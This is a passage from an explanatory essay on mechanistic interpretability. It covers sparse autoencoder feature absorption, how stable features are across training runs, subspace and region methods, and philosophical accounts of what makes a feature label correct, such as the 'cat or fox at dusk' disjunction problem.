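They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the main feature is completely inactive and one other feature dominates. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also measures partial absorption, where the main features are active but contribute too little of the letter's direction. *Tree SAE* (2026) addresses the cause by having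 the SAE learn the hierarchy of general and specific features.

An accurate label for feature 6510 would be "starts with S, except in words that have their own feature". But that exception comes from how the SAE divides information among its features, and the model itself still represents "short" as starting with S.

### What recurs when researchers train the SAE again

If features were the model's own units, a new SAE trained on the same activations should find them again. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) cites a study by Paulo and Belrose in which SAEs trained on Llama-3-8B from different starting values shared only about 30% of their features.

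Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked at which features come back. They trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, each with 16,384 features and different starting values. A feature counted as recurring in another SAE if some feature there had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, features recurred in about 75% of the other SAEs. Stable features, which recurred in at least 95% of them, differed from unstable features, which recurred in at most 5%:

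| | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the dictionary | 52% | 10% |
| Average share of tokens that activate a feature | 0.44% | 0.18% |
| Labels containing "phrase" | 32.0% | 4.1% |
| Labels containing "substring" | 11.3% | 38.9% |

Stable features also had better labels, as measured by detection scores. Unstable features tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Given only a label, GPT-5 correctly identified the feature as stable or unstable 88% of the time. Deleting unstable features did little harm to the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues deleted four times as many of them to make up for their being active less often.

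As a group, however, the unstable features from one run occupied nearly the same subspace as those from another, so they weren't just noise. A map can locate every town by its distance north and east, or by its distance north-east and south-east, and nothing about the towns makes either pair of axes more correct. Similarly, when several features share a few dimensions, different sets of directions may work equally well for an SAE.

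To test this explanation, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data from 80 unrelated directions in a 32-dimensional space and 20 more that all lay in one plane. SAEs found the 80 directions in nearly every run, but their features for the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the shared subspace is much bigger. By one measure, the unstable features filled 59 to 65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. We therefore learn much less from the recurrence of this subspace than we would from the recurrence of a plane.

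A feature that recurs across SAE training runs isn't necessarily a unit of the model. Every sparsity penalty favours absorbing "starts with S" into "short", so the "starts with S" feature could fail to fire on "short" in every run. Recurrence is still a useful check alongside label scores. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable across runs, although their labels could still score well.

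Feature stability also depends on the type of SAE. SAEs with the older penalty on total activity had almost no unstable features, but reconstructed the activations less well than SAEs that keep a fixed number of features active. Gerasimov and colleagues also cite Leask and colleagues, who found that features change with dictionary size and argued that SAEs don't find a standard set of units.

Delisle and Tan found that the features whose deletion does the most damage can be the least stable. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most damaging features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. They traced this to a few unusually large activation values. In the middle layers of the models they studied, these values put 70 to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction.

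Suppose that this direction is the first axis and the SAE has to reconstruct the activation (10, 0). It can use one feature along the axis with an activity of 10, or two features with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with an activity of 6.25, because their second coordinates cancel. Training that limits only the number of active features barely favours one solution over the other, and each run may find a different one. Deleting either feature of the pair leaves the other's second coordinate uncancelled. In the four models where Delisle and Tan checked, such leftovers accounted for 88 to 100% of the damage.

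These features would be poor candidates for labels, yet researchers often choose which features to study by how much damage deleting them does. To fix this, Delisle and Tan remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back to the output afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 features that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Across whole dictionaries, the share remained between 44 and 68%. The troublesome features made up only about 1% of each dictionary, so the result is compatible with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that stable features usually matter more.

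### Labelling subspaces and regions instead

If the individual directions in a subspace are arbitrary, it may be better to label the subspace as a whole. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, treat a subspace as a variable and the features inside it as the variable's possible values. For example, the previous token can be "the" or "Alice" but never both, so the features for previous tokens can overlap without interfering.

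Their method rotates the activation space and divides its dimensions into groups, looking for a division in which every activation has a close neighbour within each group. Suppose each activation is the sum of two arrows of varying length, one pointing in any of three directions in a horizontal plane and the other in either direction along the vertical axis. In the horizontal plane, the activations fall on three lines, so most have close neighbours. A division that paired the vertical axis with one of the horizontal axes would spread them across the plane. The method also merges groups that carry too much information about each other.

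Huang and Hahn tested the subspaces on known circuits in GPT-2. They patched one subspace at a time to see whether the effect of changing, say, the previous token was concentrated in a single subspace. On a scale from 0 to 1, concentration averaged 0.71 for their method, 0.21 for a random division and 0.38 for the better of two divisions based on PCA.

A subspace needs a different kind of label from a single direction. "The previous token is 'the'" might describe one direction, while "the identity of the previous token" describes the whole subspace. To test the broader label, a researcher would patch in many values and check that the model treats each as a different previous token. However, the broader label doesn't identify which value is present, and the number of variables depends on the researcher's threshold for merging groups.

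Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide the activation space by location instead. They describe an activation $x$ in region $k$ as

$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \epsilon,$$

where $\mu_k$ is the centre of the region, the columns of $W_k$ are ten directions along which activations vary there, $z$ says how far the activation has moved along each, and $\epsilon$ is noise. They fitted up to 32,000 such regions to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. One region covered films, and its local directions separated genres. Another covered the token "National", and its local directions separated the contexts in which the word occurs.

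To label a region, GPT-5-mini read 25 passages typical of it. For each local direction, it read the 12 passages farthest along the direction and the 12 farthest the opposite way, and labelled the two ends separately. These direction labels apply only within their region. A direction may mean different things in different regions, so local labels would suit BERT's neuron 221, which seemed to respond to songs in one dataset and historical dates in another.

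Regions did well in tests of their effects. In five of eight cases on patching tasks, they beat a strong method trained on labelled examples. Moving an activation towards a region's centre usually worked better than steering with SAE features, often scoring about twice as high.

But regions don't remove the arbitrary choices. Rotating the local directions within their subspace leaves the fit unchanged, so the data don't determine which ten directions to label. Using more regions also made each one narrower, much as SAE features split in larger dictionaries. The labellers rarely chose "no pattern", but people found patterns just as easily in the examples that most strongly activated random directions in BERT.

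### Does every concept have a direction?

Labelling some features requires only the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, which says that some properties correspond to directions. Understanding a whole model by cataloguing its features also requires that all of the model's computation run through directions, and that each direction have a single meaning people can understand. Critics call this combination the strong feature hypothesis.

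A system can act on knowledge without storing it as a feature. A chess program may prefer a move because a search through thousands of positions favoured it, even though no part of the program stores the reason. Similarly, a language model might produce legal knight moves because many small circuits each handle some positions, without any feature for the rule. At least some knowledge must work this way. If a model needed a feature for every rule it follows, it would also need rules for using those features, then features for those rules, and so on without end.

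Other variables might have a direction but no recognisable meaning. If a model counted the steps of some internal procedure, the count might correspond to nothing in the text, so top-activating examples wouldn't reveal it. A larger set of features won't necessarily help either. In the extreme case, an SAE could have one feature for every activation in its training data, which would let it reconstruct them perfectly without explaining anything.

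Activations alone also can't always identify a model's units. Suppose a model processes text about blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers use colour and shape separately. The natural features would be "blue", "red", "square" and "circle", with two active at a time. But an SAE could instead use one feature for each combination, such as "blue square", with only one active at a time. By the same arithmetic as for "short", this lowers the penalty from 2 to about 1.41. Another model could have identical activations but use the four combinations in its later layers. No analysis of the activations could distinguish the two models' units.

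One reply is that SAE training doesn't always favor features for combinations of properties. If three properties of one kind and three of another are present at once, a feature for each property means six active features, while a feature for each pairing means nine. However, the model may not use the sparser description.

A better reply is to look at what happens later in the network. If the "blue square" and "blue circle" features have the same effect on everything that depends on colour, a researcher can conclude that the model treats blue as a unit, even though the SAE has no separate feature for blue. Transcoders use some of this information by learning what an MLP does with its input, and other methods try to divide the weights themselves into parts.

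We can also accept a translation that uses different units from the model's own. If we know that a model represents blue squares, we also know that it has information about colour and shape. That may be enough to check whether the information is present, but not to explain how the model processes it.

Directions can be useful even if the strong hypothesis is false. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, knew of no variable in a pretrained large language model that affects the output and needs a non-linear representation, although some variables, such as the weekday circle, need several dimensions. But researchers have mostly searched for linear representations, so they would probably have missed other kinds.

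### Cat, or fox at dusk?

Suppose researchers have settled on a unit and know that it activates only on passages about cats and passages about foxes at dusk. It could represent "cat", which would make its activation on the foxes an error, or "cat or fox at dusk", which would make every activation correct. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

If meaning depends only on correlation, the longer label wins. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, measures how much information one variable carries about another by their mutual information,

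$$I(X,Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y),$$

where $H(X)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ in bits and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains once we know $Y$. Suppose that out of 1,000 passages, 90 are about cats and 10 are about foxes at dusk, and the feature is active on exactly these 100. Whether it is active on a random passage is uncertain by 0.47 bits. Knowing whether the passage is about a cat removes 0.39 bits of that uncertainty, while knowing whether it is about a cat or a fox at dusk removes all of it.

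A label that lists everything that activates a feature will always do best on this measure, so no feature could ever be wrong. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) distinguishes information about a cause, which is always true, from a representation, which can be false. According to *Use and usability* (2026), we can speak of error only if we assume a task or a limit on how the system can read the information. For example, if the task is to find faces, a response to a face-like object is a mistake.

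Correlation is also too common to establish representation. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, imagine throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might work out from the ripples which word the letters spelled, but the pond doesn't represent that word.

In accounts based on use, what a state represents therefore depends on what the system does with the information the state carries. For Yetman, a state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can exploit this information, doing so lets the system behave reliably towards the thing, and the state helps cause that behaviour. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and about the ink available at the printing works. A traveller uses it to find streets, so it represents the streets and not the ink.

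We can often decide between the two labels for the cat feature by looking at how the model uses it. If the feature makes "purred" and "litter tray" more likely even in passages about foxes, the model is treating the foxes as cats, which supports the label "cat", with the foxes as errors. If the feature only promotes phrases that suit both animals, such as "slipped under the fence", the longer label fits better, or perhaps a broader one such as "small animal in a garden".

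Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns this approach into tests for language models, based on the conditions of information, use and possible misrepresentation. Harding's example is a BERT model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, possibly because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing only the word's part-of-speech information from verb to noun should correct the judgement. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) uses similar conditions for beliefs, but adds coherence and uniformity and treats the misrepresentation condition as redundant.

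Use alone may not rule out the longer label. Geiger and colleagues discuss a network that decides whether two things are the same and gets one pair wrong. The algorithm "compare the two" matches the network on every other pair, while "compare the two, except for this pair" matches it on all of them. Under their strict definition, the network implements the algorithm with the exception. Calling the network's answer on that pair a mistake means preferring the simpler algorithm even though it fits less well. They suggest that simpler algorithms may predict behaviour better in general, or that a larger system may treat the answer as an error and push the network to correct it.

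On accounts based on function, what a state represents depends on why the system has it. Harding's example is the philosopher Nicholas Shea's theory, on which a state represents a property when its information about the property helps explain how the system performs a task that learning or selection has shaped it to do. For a language model, training on next-token prediction is an obvious source of such tasks. If promoting "purred" lowered the loss on passages about cats and raised it on passages about foxes, training kept the feature because of its effect on the cat passages. Its function would then be to track cats, and its activity on foxes would be an error.

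Training histories aren't always so clear. Later training often rewards something other than next-token prediction, and a feature might help with both animals. Philosophers also disagree about whether a system misrepresents when it works as usual but the input is unlike anything that shaped it. Yetman objects to tying representation to success, because someone who consistently holds a map the wrong way round will reliably get lost but is still using a map.

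SAE features create a further difficulty, because the language model's training did not shape how the SAE divides its activations. Feature 6510 does not activate on "short", which would look like an error if the feature's function were to represent "starts with S". But the model still spells "short" correctly, because feature 1085 supplies the same information. The direction that both features contribute to is a better candidate for this meaning.

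### Labels as tools for prediction

A pragmatist may reply that a label is a tool for predicting when a feature will be active and what will happen if someone changes it. On this view, no further fact makes one label the true one, so we don't need to settle what a feature labelled "cat" really means. People predict a calculator's answers from the rules of arithmetic without first deciding whether its circuits represent numbers.

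On this view, the choice between labels depends on what the label is for. "Cat" is short and covers 90% of the passages that activate the feature, which may be enough for someone browsing a dictionary of features. Someone using the feature to count mentions of cats in a collection of nature writing would need to know about the foxes. Tests on new text can also show that both labels are too narrow, as they would if badgers at dusk activated the feature. Harding describes a similar approach as a kind of pragmatism, because the tests come first and supporters of different theories can all use them.

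The pragmatic view fits current practice well, since simulation scores, detection scores and most steering tests measure prediction. It also explains why a feature can have separate labels for its input and output without either being false. It sets a lower standard for labels than the search for a uniquely correct description, which found many equally good explanations even in tiny networks.

But on this view a feature has no single correct label, since two researchers with different purposes could give it incompatible labels and both be right. The view also weakens explanations of errors. If "cat" is only a convenient summary of the feature's activity, saying "the model mistook the fox for a cat" may just repeat that the feature was active on a passage about a fox, without explaining what went wrong. Harding considers explaining failures a major reason for studying representations.

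Labels also have to work in situations that nobody has tested. Suppose the labels "false statement" and "statement that most people reject" predict a feature's activity equally well on all available text. They would still give different predictions for a true claim that almost nobody believes. A pragmatist can answer that this is just another prediction to test, and that predictions about interventions count too. That is a good answer when researchers can build the test. Otherwise, they need some other reason to trust one label over the other, and evidence about what the model computes could provide it.

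### Features that people have no word for

"Cat or fox at dusk" seems an odd meaning partly because English has no word for it. If English had a common word for small animals that cross gardens in the evening, the label might look as simple as "cat". A model learns distinctions that help it predict text, and people may never have found some of them useful enough to name.

When no single word describes a feature, a phrase often can. For example, "35 to 55 characters into the line" precisely describes one of Claude's line-break features. Features are harder to label when their examples seem to belong together but nobody can say why. An explainer model asked for a short phrase will probably pick the nearest familiar concept, and the label may score fairly well because that concept overlaps with the feature.

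Researchers could test such a feature without a label by showing people or a scorer model passages that activate it and passages that don't, then asking them to classify new ones. If the people or scorer succeed, the category is learnable, and researchers could coin a name for it and define it by examples. If they fail, the model being studied may still use the category, since people might miss what the passages share.

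Shafran and colleagues found that, on average, 75% of the SAE features active on a passage couldn't be directly interpreted from context. Some of these may represent concepts people have no word for, while others may be meaningless, arbitrary divisions of the kind that change from one SAE to the next, and it is hard to tell which are which. A feature that recurs across SAEs and affects the output consistently is a better candidate for an unnamed concept than one that appears in only one run.
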